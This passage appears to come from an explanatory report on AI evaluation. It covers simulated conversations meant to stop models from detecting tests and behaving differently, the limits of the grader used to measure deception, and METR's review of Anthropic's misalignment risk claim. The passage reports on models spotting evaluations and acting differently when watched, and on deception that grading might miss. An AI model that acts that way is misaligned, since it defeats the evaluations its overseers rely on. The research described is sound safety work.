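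Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to detect a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The criterion is not fully independent, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If it misses a kind of deception, both rates will be too low and the forecast may still look accurate. The simulation can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

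Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat. This version of the test correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between versions of a model. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. OpenAI reports that it has already used the private simulations to inform deployment decisions.

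A later update can also remove the cause of a low rate of harm. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that the methods in Anthropic's risk report would detect a higher risk. A more capable successor could therefore be more dangerous even if its safety scores stayed the same.
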